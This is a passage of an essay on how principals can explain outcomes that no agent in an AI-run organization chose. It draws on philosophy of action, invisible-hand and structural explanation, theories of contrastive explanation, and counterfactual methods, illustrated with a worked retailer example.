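# Contrastive and counterfactual explanation when no one decided an outcome

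## Outcomes that no one decided

A contrastive explanation states why one thing happened rather than another. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for another outcome to occur. Most people instead explain what a firm or public body does by giving the reason somebody decided on it, for example that the board closed a plant because it was losing money. That works when somebody did decide, but organizations also produce results that none of their members chose. A person who asks why such a result happened can ask one member after another without finding anyone who knows. Should that person keep looking for a reason, or ask what would have had to differ?

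The person asking is often a principal, meaning a person or body that an organization acts for and that has the right to direct it, such as an owner, a board or a minister. A principal seems especially likely to meet the problem in an AI-run organization, meaning a firm, agency or other body in which AI agents do most of the work and make most of the choices. An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions of its own. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of trust and security in systems of many such agents, describes agents with specialized roles that split up a task, share context and work toward a goal over long periods. It calls the resulting decision-making "emergent and often opaque". In one of its hypothetical examples, a procurement agent and a logistics agent leak sensitive data while coordinating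 a supply chain. Each agent does its job, and no one planned the leak. The review surveys concepts and does not measure how often such things happen.

### What it takes to decide an outcome

A decision-maker's reason is the consideration for which a person, agent or body chose an outcome. The idea comes from the philosophy of action. Donald Davidson held that an action is explained by a "primary reason", which is a desire for some end together with a belief that the action will serve it. This pair must also have caused the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates the causal requirement with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. Larry may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. If the soda did not move him to go, it is not part of why he went, even if it would have justified the trip. Philosophers who reject Davidson's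 causal theory still have to separate the reason that moved someone from the reasons that merely could have. Some do this by asking what the person would have done in different circumstances. On this view, Mary ate the asparagus for her health if she would have eaten it even had it tasted bad, and would have left it had it been unhealthy.

For an AI agent, the pair of desire and belief becomes the objective it pursued and the information it acted on. One can use this idea without settling whether a program has desires or beliefs in the full sense.

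A reason explains an action only under certain descriptions of it. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. These are three descriptions of one action, and the man acted intentionally under only the first two. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose theory of action is the main rival to Davidson's, made the same point with a man who works a pump. If he is asked why he is pumping water and replies that he was not aware he was doing that, then he is not pumping water intentionally, though he may be doing something else intentionally.

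An outcome is therefore undecided if no person, agent or body chose it under the description the principal is asking about. To test this, one takes the outcome in the principal's own words and asks whether anyone who contributed to it was acting to bring it about. The test concerns what people aimed at, however certain or uncertain they were that it would happen. In another of Davidson's examples, a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies but doubts that he is succeeding. Davidson argued that if all ten come out, the man has made them intentionally.

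### The closure of North

Suppose AI agents run a grocery retailer that delivers in two regions, North and South, each starting with 100 orders a week. In week 1 a pricing agent raises the delivery fee in North, and North loses 15 orders. In week 2 a forecasting agent cuts North's stock, and North loses another 15. In week 3 a logistics agent merges North's delivery routes, which slows deliveries, and North loses 15 more. Under an old rule, the firm closes any region that falls below 70 orders. North has exactly 70 after week 2 and stays open, but it falls to 55 in week 3 and closes. South has the same fee rise and route change but no stock cut, and it stays open.

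| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly orders at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Effect of the higher delivery fee | −15 | −15 |
| Effect of the stock cut | −15 | no cut |
| Effect of the merged routes | −15 | −15 |
| Weekly orders at the end | 55 | 70 |
| Result under the rule (close below 70) | closes in week 3 | stays open |

Each agent had a reason. The pricing agent has to make deliveries pay for themselves, and the old fee did not cover the cost of a van. The forecasting agent has to keep waste under a limit. Too much of North's fresh food was spoiling, but South's waste was within the limit, so the agent left South alone. The logistics agent minimizes the cost per delivery, and one full route costs less than two half-empty ones. A manager wrote the rule years ago so that the firm would not keep paying rent on depots with too few customers, and software has applied it ever since.

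The owner now asks, "Why did we close North?" The pricing agent would reply as Anscombe's man at the pump does. It was only raising a fee. Without the closure rule, it would have raised the fee by the same amount and for the same reason, and the other two agents would likewise have cut the stock and merged the routes. That is good evidence that closing North was not among the agents' reasons. Uncovered van costs, spoiled food and half-empty routes are reasons for a fee, a stock level and a timetable, and even together they are no one's reason for closing a region. The firm may have had an excellent reason to close North, such as a ruinous lease on the depot. But like the cream soda in Larry's case, that reason does not explain what happened if nobody acted on it.

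Somebody did decide some of the outcomes in the same three weeks. The answer to both "Why did the fee go up in North?" and "Why do we close regions below 70?" is a decision-maker's reason. Whether an outcome counts as undecided depends on the question, so the test ties this to the principal's description.

### How undecided outcomes come about

The closure combines two mechanisms, and the simpler one is addition. *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (Nozick, 1994) returns to a term that Nozick had coined twenty years earlier, after Adam Smith. An invisible-hand explanation shows that a pattern that seems to require conscious design came from the interactions of agents who had no such pattern in mind. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave the first full analysis of the idea in 1978. As quoted in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987), she wrote that the mechanism "aggregates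 the dispersed actions of individuals into the overall pattern", and the individuals neither foresee nor intend the result.

Her main worked case is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. It places 70 people, 35 white and 35 black, at random in a row of houses. Each wants only to avoid being in the minority among their eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, and anyone in the minority moves to the closest spot where they would not be. After two rounds of moves, everyone is satisfied and the row consists of six segregated clusters. No one wanted clusters, and any resident who truthfully answered "why did you segregate the street?" would talk about one house and its eight neighbours.

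On Ullmann-Margalit's account, an outcome counts as undecided only if the agents know nothing about the pattern. Tieffenbach (2013), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, finds this too strict, because an agent may foresee an outcome without acting for its sake. Doctors, for example, may give a treatment that they know will lead to a patient's death without intending to kill the patient. Suppose the logistics agent had worked out that merging the routes would take North to 55 and trigger the rule, and merged them anyway to save on vans. By Tieffenbach's standard, and by the test above, the closure is still undecided. The owner is unlikely to find that satisfying, but can now ask why the agent went ahead although North would close, and the answer is the saving on vans. Tieffenbach also allows invisible-hand explanations where agents do aim at the result, so long as they do not act jointly. Such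 outcomes fail the test, since somebody has a reason for them.

Tieffenbach quotes a harder problem from the economist Tyler Cowen, which is how detailed a description of an outcome an agent must intend before the outcome counts as intended. Nozick's best-known case has met this objection. He argued that a minimal state could arise from firms that sell protection, without anyone intending one. Gerald Gaus replied that a firm seeking a monopoly on authorizing force is already aiming at something very close to a state. It would be similarly unclear whether an agent instructed to "shrink regions that lose money" intended the outcome for North. Tying the test to the principal's wording reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it.

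The other mechanism in North's case is a standing rule. Nozick distinguishes processes in which each part adjusts to its surroundings, as in Schelling's row, from filters, which remove whatever does not fit a pattern. The retailer's rule is a filter. Someone who saw only the surviving regions would notice that each has at least 70 orders and might think a shrewd manager chose them. A rule can also produce an undecided outcome without any adding up. For example, a licensing agency's software might reject every application that stays incomplete for 90 days, and a hospital's last document might arrive on day 91. A minister who asks why the agency turned down the hospital will find the author of the 90-day rule, who has a good reason for the rule but has never heard of the hospital. Nozick remarks that where someone has designed an institution to yield a pattern, the pattern is invisible to those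 inside it "but not to its designers". The author of a rule can therefore explain the rule, but that explains the outcome only if the author set the rule with this case in view.

Unlike a rule, which acts when a condition holds, a default persists because nothing happens. For example, the retailer's warehouse lease might renew for five years unless someone cancels it by the end of June. If no agent has the task of reviewing leases, the lease renews without anyone having decided to keep it. If an agent had reviewed the lease in May and left it alone because the rent was fair, the visible events would be identical, but the renewal would have a decision-maker's reason. An organization that records actions but not reviews will not be able to tell its owner whether anyone considered the renewal.

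A vote can produce a result that every voter rejects, even though everyone takes part and has a view on the question. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. In one of their cases, the three employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

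| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each employee's views are consistent, and each opposes giving up the pay rise. But if the employees vote on each of the three conditions and the company draws the conclusion from the majorities, which List and Pettit call the premise-driven procedure, they lose the pay rise. If they vote directly on whether to give it up, they keep it. If software collects the three majorities and moves the money, no one has decided that the employees should lose the pay rise. If the employees meet, see what their answers imply and adopt the result, then the company as a body has chosen it because the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss is bearable,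 a reason that none of its members accepts. Philosophers dispute whether a group can have reasons of its own in that sense.

A better voting method does not solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure for turning individual judgments into collective ones always yields a complete, consistent and logically closed set if it also accepts any combination of rational individual views, counts every member alike and treats every proposition by the same method. A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of these demands, and which one it gives up matters to a principal. If the group names a member whose judgment settles conflicts, there is again someone to ask for a reason. If it settles the premises first, its judgments are consistent, but still nobody holds the conclusion. It can also require large majorities and leave some questions open. With four propositions, a majority must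 exceed three-quarters to guarantee consistency, which for three voters means unanimity. The employees would then agree to keep their pay rise but have no collective view on the danger, the guard or the loss.

Timing can also determine an outcome. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) studied "organized anarchies", organizations with inconsistent preferences, methods that their members do not understand, and people who come and go. Universities were their main case. They argued that a decision there results from four fairly independent streams: problems, solutions, participants, and occasions on which the organization has to produce something that counts as a decision, such as signing a contract or filling a post. Each occasion is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at hand.

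Cohen and his co-authors turned this into a computer simulation with 10 choices, 20 problems and 10 decision makers over 20 periods. In every period, each problem was attached to the available choice that looked closest to completion, and each decision maker put effort into the choice that looked closest to completion. A choice was made once the effort spent on it covered the needs of the problems then attached to it. They varied the workload, the spread of effort among the decision makers, and the rules on which problems and which people could reach which choices, which gave 81 types of organization. They ran each type with four orders of arrival, for a total of 324 runs.

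The total effort available was always enough to solve every problem, and under the lightest load it was three times enough. Yet on average 12.3 of the 20 problems remained unsolved, while only one choice in ten was not made. Many choices were made by "oversight", quickly and before any problem had attached itself to them, or by "flight", after the problems holding them up had moved to another choice. Only 40 per cent of choices resolved a problem. In organizations with a ranking of importance, flight and oversight accounted for 86 per cent of the important choices that came up early, against 54 per cent of the unimportant ones. The paper connects this with the important choices in real organizations "which often appear to just happen".

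A decision by flight at the retailer could begin with complaints about late parcels holding up the renewal of a courier contract for two weeks. Then the yearly budget review opens, the agents handling the complaints take them there, and the renewal goes through because no objection remains. The agent that signed did so because the contract was about to lapse, but the owner will ask why the retailer kept a courier that delivers late, which nobody chose to do.

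The exact percentages deserve caution. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *The garbage can model of organizational choice*, rebuilt the simulation and judged that some of the original results may be artifacts of modelling choices. A later rebuild of the original program has cast doubt on the way it sorted choices into the three styles. The main finding has held up better. Fioretti and Lomi confirmed the basic insights over a wide range of conditions, and most decisions again solve nothing in the Computational Model Library's *The Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, a version in which members can also pass difficult problems to colleagues. People seem to behave somewhat as the model assumes. Knudsen, Warglien and Yi, in *Garbage Can in the Lab*, found that most of their human subjects followed a strategy consistent with the original model, though with some diversity. How far this carries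 over to AI agents is uncertain. The model depends on scarce attention, and a firm can start more copies of an agent when work piles up. On the other hand, agents that go to whichever task is nearest completion are easy to build, and the simulation's rule about effort requires little more than that.

### When "no one decided" hides a choice

Someone who did design an outcome could also plausibly blame any of these mechanisms for it. Nozick calls an explanation "hidden-hand" when it shows that events that looked accidental or unrelated came from somebody's design.

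Suppose that the retailer's manager of South, a human, wants North's vans. She knows the old rule, has seen the plans for the fee rise and the merged routes, and can work out that these will leave both regions at 70, just safe. So she has the waste limit for North lowered. The forecasting agent finds spoilage above the limit and cuts the stock. Orders fall by 15 three times and North closes at 55, as before. The agents' logs match those of the original version except for the waste limit, and each agent's account of its reasons is sincere and correct. But the manager had the limit lowered in order to close North, so this time someone decided the outcome.

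Even a complete account of the agents' reasons therefore cannot establish that no one decided the outcome. The test covers every person and body whose acts contributed, including those who set the limits, wrote the rules and chose the defaults. To narrow the search, Curren suggests that we can rule out design if no single person or group had the power to bring the result about, made an effort to do so and foresaw that it would follow. The manager of South met all three conditions. A board member who saw the closure coming and let it happen had power and foresight but made no effort, and so does not meet Curren's conditions, though an owner would want to know about it.

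Suspicion can also mislead. Nozick notes that hidden-hand explanations tend toward theories of a ruling class or, at the extreme, of conspiracy, and three ordinary local reasons are as consistent with an unintended closure as with a deliberate one. We could tell the two apart by finding out when the waste limit changed, who requested the change, what that person knew about the rule, and whether the reason they gave for the new limit would have held up if it had not closed North.

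An outcome that no one decided can later be maintained on purpose. Nozick sketches how a ruling class could arise through schools, marriages and shared business without anyone intending it, and could then deliberately maintain itself. The same can happen with the closure of North. If an owner reads the notice in week 4 and could reopen the region, but leaves it shut to save the rent, the owner has made a choice. "No one decided" is then a false answer to why North is still closed.

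## Contrastive explanation: why this rather than that

If nobody chose to close North, then "Why did we close North?" has no answer of the kind the owner probably hoped for. It does have good answers of another kind if the owner says what to compare the closure with. The owner could ask why North closed while South stayed open, or why North closed in week 3 rather than week 2, when its orders had already fallen a long way. Each of these questions has a short, correct answer, even though no one was aiming at the result.

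In a "why this rather than that" question, philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Changing the foil can change the answer even when the fact stays the same. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, borrows an example in which a peasant attributes a famine in India to the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization attributes it to the government's failure to stock food. The two need not disagree, since the drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why it struck India rather than other countries.

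### How a foil picks out an answer

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which is identified by a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation. The topic, Pₖ, is the fact to be explained. The contrast class, X, is a set of propositions containing the topic and its foils. The relevance relation, R, determines what sort of thing counts as a reason, for example a motive, a preceding event or a function. The question is the triple ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩, and a direct answer has the form "Pₖ in contrast to the rest of X because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that Pₖ is true, that every other member of X is false, that A is true, and that A bears the relation R to the topic and the contrast class.

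The same fact can therefore have an explanation under one relation and none under another. Van Fraassen imagines someone asking why he got up at seven. If the questioner wants the events that led to it, van Fraassen can reply that the milkman's clatter woke him. If the questioner wants a motive, he has to say there wasn't really one, because he had no plans for the day and got up from habit.

The closure of North is a case like this. On van Fraassen's account, a why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that nothing else in the contrast class is true, and that some true proposition bears the relation R to them. If the owner wants somebody's motive for closing North, no true proposition bears that relation. "No one decided" is then a corrective answer, van Fraassen's term for a reply that denies something the question presupposes. If the owner keeps the topic and the contrast class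 but asks for causes, the question has true answers. It was still reasonable to ask for a motive, because an owner who has not yet looked into the case knows nothing that rules one out, and van Fraassen requires only that for the question to arise.

Kitcher and Wesley Salmon criticized the relation R. If van Fraassen puts no limits on it, anything can count as an explanation, and a manager could explain the closure by the phase of the moon. If he does limit it, they argued, he must grant that theories have an objective virtue besides fitting the phenomena, which he would not accept. An owner can avoid this problem by requiring explanations to cite causes, as the accounts by Lewis and Lipton below do.

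In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel also argued that explanations depend on a contrast, and he called this explanatory relativity. In his best-known example, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. His answer explains why he robs banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than leading an honest life. An owner who asks why North closed, and means "without anybody looking at it", may likewise hear only that orders fell to 55.

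David Lewis proposed in 1986 that to explain why P happened rather than a foil Q, one has to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. His example was his visit to Monash University, rather than Oxford, in 1979. The invitation from Monash explains why he went there rather than to Oxford, because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. His wish to be among good friends does not explain it, because he had good friends at Oxford too, and the same wish would have been a cause of his going there.

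Lipton rejected the proposal because it counts too many causes as explanations. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. If both have had syphilis, Smith's syphilis cannot explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis. But it passes Lewis's test, since it caused Smith's paresis and would not have caused Jones's. The same problem arises with the retailer. North's fee rise was a cause of North's closure and would not have been a cause of South's, so Lewis would have to count it as explaining why North closed rather than South, even though South had the same fee rise.

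Lipton also considered restating the proposal in terms of types of cause, but found that this excludes some good explanations. Suppose Lewis goes only where he is invited. If he had gone to Oxford, an invitation would have been among the causes. Under the revised version, the Monash invitation would then not count as an explanation, even if Oxford had never invited him.

Lipton's own account starts from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for the cause of an effect by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, quote the difference condition that Lipton drew from this method. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q has to name something that helped to cause P, and nothing corresponding to it may have occurred in the events that led to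 not-Q. For North and South, P is North's closure, Q is South's closure, and not-Q is South's staying open. The stock cut meets the condition because it helped to close North and South had no such cut, but the fee rise does not meet it.

Lipton acknowledged that the condition is vague in some respects. It does not define which events "correspond", though the fact that Cambridge did not invite Lewis either plainly has no bearing on why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. It also does not specify what to do when fact and foil differ in several ways at once, as they nearly always will.

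Lipton explains why a foil also makes a question easier to answer. Asking why North closed partly means asking how things would have been different earlier if it had not closed, and there are far too many possibilities. A foil focuses the question on one alternative and holds fixed whatever the fact and the foil have in common. Comparing North with South holds fixed the fee, the routes, the rule and every other similarity, including those the owner doesn't know about.

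The narrower answer is often more useful. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. A complete explanation of the smoke would include many things the engine needs to run at all, and removing one of them might only stop the car. The owner would do better to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

### Four foils for one closure

The owner of the retailer can set the closure of North against at least four foils.

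| Why did North close… | What the comparison fixes | What explains the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| rather than South? | the fee rise, the merged routes, the rule | the stock cut |
| in week 3 rather than week 2? | the fee rise, the stock cut, the rule | the merged routes |
| rather than stay open? | very little, unless the owner says more | any one of the three changes, or the rule |
| rather than go to a person for review? | the fall to 55 orders | the lack of a review step |

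Both the South and week 2 questions compare the closure with something that actually happened, as the famine question compares a dry year with a wet one. The stock cut cannot explain why North closed in week 3 rather than week 2, because it was already in place in week 2. The merged routes cannot explain why North closed rather than South, because South's routes merged too. An owner who heard the answer to only one of these questions might take it for the only cause of the closure.

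"Rather than stay open" is harder to explain because there is no second case to compare. If any one of the three changes had not happened, North would have ended with 70 orders, and without the rule it would have stayed open with 55. Lipton acknowledges that his condition does not work smoothly here. He gives the example of a particle that a field deflects from a straight path, where the field clearly made the difference although there is no second particle without a field. He thought the remedy was to add a counterfactual component to the condition, and formal models for this now exist.

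The missing review step raises a different problem. Lipton's condition requires something present in the history of the fact, but here the explanation is an absence. Lavelle and colleagues amend the condition so that one may also cite the absence of an event from the history of P where a corresponding event is present in the history of not-Q. In their example, Daisy's plant died because she did not water it. They add that any contrast can be reversed. If North closed rather than South because North had a stock cut, then South stayed open rather than North because South had none.

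But absences are easy to find. If Clover leaves the milk out and it goes off, it is also true that the Queen did not put it in the fridge. Lavelle and colleagues argue that the foil keeps such absences out of the explanation. Someone who asks why the milk went off is normally comparing this with a day on which Clover put it away, and the Queen did not put it away on either day.

They also describe a test for any such claim, called difference closure. We make the history of the fact just like the history of the foil and see whether the foil results. A housekeeper may admit that he did not water Daisy's plant and still deny that it died for that reason, because a disease would have killed it anyway. The test separates two questions in the retailer's case. A review step would have sent North's closure to a person, so the missing step explains why the closure did not go to one. But that person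 might have looked at the 55 orders and closed North anyway, so "Nobody reviewed it" does not yet explain why North closed rather than stayed open.

No one at the retailer weighed closing North against closing South, or considered doing it a week earlier. This matters for explanations that cite a reason, because the pricing agent's reason can explain why it set this fee rather than a lower one only if it was choosing between them. The difference condition concerns only causes, so the contrastive form suits outcomes that no one decided. Lavelle and colleagues ask why life evolved on Earth and not on Mars, which is a good question even though nobody chose either outcome.

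For the same reason, a contrastive explanation cannot show that an outcome *was* undecided. Suppose again that the manager of South had the waste limit lowered in order to close North. The stock cut still distinguishes North from South, so the answer does not change.

### Disputes over the form

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that to explain why P rather than Q is to explain "P and not Q". On this view, someone who explains why North closed rather than South has to explain both why North closed and why South did not. Lipton gave a counterexample, which Gijsbers defends in *Explanation and determination* (2011). Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* when both were on the same evening. It may not explain why he went to *Jumpers*, since it does not explain why he went out at all. If it doesn't, then it is possible to explain a contrast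 without explaining the fact itself, which Temple's view rules out.

John Carroll, who takes Temple's side, replied that the preference does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers seems right to find this strange. Someone who hates contemporary plays but hates older ones even more has the same preference, and it would be a bizarre explanation of why they went to the theatre. Gijsbers suggests that a foil lets the person answering assume that one of the two things happened. Temple's side could add this assumption to its theory, but once "either P or Q" is given, an explanation of P is already an explanation of not-Q, so the conjunction "P and not-Q" adds nothing to P.

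Temple's view does better where fact and foil could both have happened, as with North and South. Gijsbers holds that fact and foil must be incompatible within a single question. He reads "Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis?" as two questions: why Smith got it instead of escaping it, and why Jones escaped it instead of getting it. One generalization, applied twice, answers both. For the retailer, the generalization would be that a region closes if it falls below 70 orders.

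Lipton accepts foils that are compatible with the fact. Someone who asks why Jane rather than Frank won a prize will not withdraw the question on learning that the committee sometimes awards two. But Lipton thinks that when we ask why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, we are really interested in Smith without paresis, and Jones is the closest case we can observe.

An owner reaches the stock cut on either reading, though Gijsbers's reading also brings in the rule. In practice, the source of the evidence matters more. As Lavelle and colleagues point out, a compatible foil usually has an actual history of its own, and the owner can look up South's records. An incompatible foil has only a possible history, and whoever constructs it must choose where it branches off from what happened. If Clover forgot the milk because of a phone call about a job, the alternative history could start with her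 putting the milk away or with the phone not ringing, and neither would be wrong.

Philosophers have argued longest about whether every explanation is contrastive. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, reviews the debate using the question of why a sample of copper burned green. This could mean why it burned green rather than yellow, why it burned rather than not, or why this sample burned green rather than another, and each version needs its own answer. Contrastivists such as van Fraassen conclude that there is always a foil, even if nobody mentions it. Paul Markwick objected that one might want to know where the green came from with no other colour in mind. A contrastivist can reply that the foil is then "not green". Michael Strevens argues that this reply counts against contrastivism, because explaining why P rather than not-P requires explaining why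 not-P failed to occur, whereas explaining why P does not.

In 2018, Gijsbers proposed that the dispute is merely verbal. On this view, a full explanation would cover every possible contrast, a contrastive explanation is part of it, and no one ever gives more than a part. Shan finds this promising, but asks whether the distinction is worth keeping if nobody ever has a full explanation, and judges that neither side has made its case. A principal probably doesn't need to settle the dispute. An owner who asks "why did North close?" with no foil in mind is asking for everything that made a difference, which no one can supply. More often the owner has a foil in mind, and the listener has to guess it, as Sutton did.

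### Questions that need a structural answer

Some foils shift the explanation away from individual events. Garfinkel describes a class of 50 in which the teacher has decided in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final exam and gets the A. Her good work does not explain this, because only one student could get an A however many wrote good exams. She got it because she wrote the best exam *and* the teacher was grading on a curve. If each student could get any of the three grades independently, there would be 3⁵⁰ possible outcomes. The curve rules out nearly all of them, and an explanation has to single out the actual outcome from those that remain.

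Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, generalizes from this. A structure is a whole whose parts constrain one another, and the best way to explain what one part does may be to explain the whole. Her example is Lisa and Larry, a couple with equal talents and no prejudice about gender roles, who have a baby and cannot afford decent childcare. Women where they live earn on average 75 per cent of what men earn. Lisa leaves her job because she wants what is best for her family, but Larry presumably wants that too, so her reason does not explain why she, rather than Larry, left. The wage gap, the cost of childcare and the fact that they cannot both stop working explain why. They would also explain why a neighbour with a quite different history and temperament made the same choice.

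This kind of stability matters to the retailer's owner. Another pricing agent with the same task would probably make the same fee rise, and North would still close. If the owner asks why three sensible changes added up to a closure, the answer has to describe the arrangement, in which three agents act on the same customers, none of them has the task of watching the total, and a rule applies below 70.

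Haslanger also uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. When the Queen enters a room and her subject Clyde stands up, the triggering cause is her entrance, which explains why he stood at that moment. The structuring cause is the etiquette that binds subjects, which explains why he stood rather than clapped. For North, the merged routes are the triggering cause. The old rule is the structuring cause, which explains why falling orders led to a closure rather than, say, an advertising campaign.

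The usual objection is that a structure can affect what people do only through their beliefs and desires, so the real explanation would be in terms of individuals. Haslanger replies that triggering and structuring causes explain different things and need not compete. Ross treats social structure as itself a causal factor, which explains by constraining what can happen. *Social structural explanation*, a review of the debate, separates structural explanations that are autonomous from psychology from those that are not. Lisa's outcome depends on her own choice. North's depends on the choices of three agents and then on software that makes no choices, so an individualist has no beliefs or desires to cite at that last step.

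### What makes a foil fair

Nearly anything that did not happen could serve as a foil, but most foils, such as North doubling its orders instead of closing, would waste the owner's time. Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, argues that a suitable foil is an outcome somebody could reasonably have expected in the same circumstances. The expectation may rest on a controversial claim, but only one that a reasonable inquirer could hold. Otherwise, he says, madmen could create controversies by fantasizing.

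One reason for such an expectation is that the two outcomes have similar histories. Lavelle and colleagues think it odd in most contexts to ask why we are alive rather than dead. But if a meteor has just missed us by a few degrees, it makes sense to ask why we are still alive rather than killed just then, because the two histories were so similar. North passes this test, since it was still open after week 2 with exactly the minimum number of orders it needed.

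A mandate can also make a foil fair, even if the foil has never happened. Khalifa treats a demand for explanation as a kind of reproach. When Tim asks why John left the dishes dirty rather than washing them, he takes John to be committed to washing them. If the board's standing instructions require a person to approve every closure, the owner is entitled to ask why North closed rather than going to a person, and the answer will reveal a breach. Without such instructions, the causal answer is still that there was no review step, but it does not follow that anyone failed to do their job.

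The third ground is a comparable unit with a different outcome. Lavelle and colleagues imagine twin brothers at sea, one of whom gets scurvy while the other, who has been eating fresh fruit and vegetables, does not. The owner can use South in the same way, but only as long as it resembles North in other respects. If a rival shop had opened in North but not in South in week 2, the owner could not tell how many of that week's 15 lost orders were due to the stock cut. Comparing North with a region that had the same stock cut would be worse, because it would hide the cut's role entirely, whether or not the person who chose the comparison meant to.

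## Counterfactual explanation: what would have had to differ

A foil is part of the question, while a counterfactual is a kind of answer, and a true counterfactual does not always explain the contrast between the outcome and its foil. Suppose the owner asks why North closed rather than South, and hears that North would have stayed open if the pricing agent had not raised the fee. This is true, but South had the same fee rise, so the answer does not explain why only North closed. An answer can also cite a difference without stating a counterfactual, such as "North had a stock cut and South did not".

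Like contrastive explanations, counterfactual ones do not require anyone to have had a reason. They also identify something that the owner may be able to change. But to know whether such an explanation is true, we have to work out what would have happened in circumstances that never arose.

### Nearest worlds and interventions

In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis held that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some possible world with both A and C is more like ours than any world with A but without C. (It is also trivially true if A is impossible.) To judge whether North would have stayed open without the stock cut, we consider the worlds without the cut that are otherwise most like ours. These worlds have the same fee, routes and rule, and North has 70 orders in them.

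Much then depends on what makes a world close. Lewis later argued that the closest worlds usually share our history until shortly before the change. In these worlds, a "small miracle", a tiny local breach of the laws of nature, brings about the change, and events then follow those laws. It matters little whether later events resemble what actually happened, so the closest world also includes anything that would have followed from the change.

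James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) relies on idealized experiments instead of possible worlds. He held that an explanation should let us answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions about how the outcome would have changed under interventions on the factors cited. An intervention sets one factor from outside, leaves the outcome's other causes alone, and affects the outcome only through that factor. Suppose a light on the retailer's dashboard turns red whenever a region falls below 70 orders. North's light turned red just before the closure, but switching it back to green by hand would not have saved North, so the light does not explain the closure. The closure rule does help to explain it, and we can use it to work out what would have happened under other thresholds. A threshold of 60 would still have closed North at 55 orders, but a threshold of 55 would not.

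Computer scientists often represent interventions with a structural causal model, a tool that Judea Pearl developed. As Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes it, the model has two sorts of variable. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, and each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value from the others. If there are no loops, the exogenous values settle everything else. For the retailer, let Fee, Stock and Routes equal 1 if the change happened and 0 if it did not. Then:

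Orders = 100 − 15 × Fee − 15 × Stock − 15 × Routes

Closed = 1 if Orders < 70, and 0 otherwise

To intervene on Stock, we replace the equation that determined it with Stock = 0 and solve the other equations again. Orders is then 70 and Closed is 0. The stock cut is therefore a but-for cause, a factor without which the outcome would not have occurred. By the same calculation, the fee rise and the merged routes are also but-for causes.

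### The nearest input that changes an output

Explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable, has mostly used a simpler method that needs no causal model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving counterfactuals to people affected by automated decisions. For example, a bank might tell an applicant with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can use this without understanding the model, which may have millions of internal variables.

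To find such a counterfactual, they search for the input closest to the real one that gives the desired output:

arg min (over x′) max (over λ) of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the actual input, such as the applicant's data |
| x′ | the counterfactual input that the search is looking for |
| f | the trained model, whose weights stay fixed |
| y′ | the output that the person wanted |
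| λ | how heavily the search penalizes missing that output |
| d(x, x′) | the distance between the two inputs |

The first term is zero when the new input gives exactly the desired output. If it misses, a larger λ makes the miss more costly, so in practice one raises λ until the output is close enough. The second term keeps x′ near x. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

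Here xₖ is the value of feature k, and MADₖ is its median absolute deviation, the median distance of the feature's values in the data from their median. Dividing by MADₖ makes a change count for less in a feature that varies a lot. Using a sum of absolute differences tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

The explanation depends heavily on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. One white student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With ordinary squared distances, the nearest input that gave an average prediction had a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible, and an exam score of 20.6. With the distance above, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam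 score rose to 34.9.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent of one another. They defend this assumption when the explanation is used to check data, since correcting an income that a bank recorded wrongly changes nothing else in the file. They also doubt that companies could build accurate causal models and explain them to the public.

### Letting the effects follow

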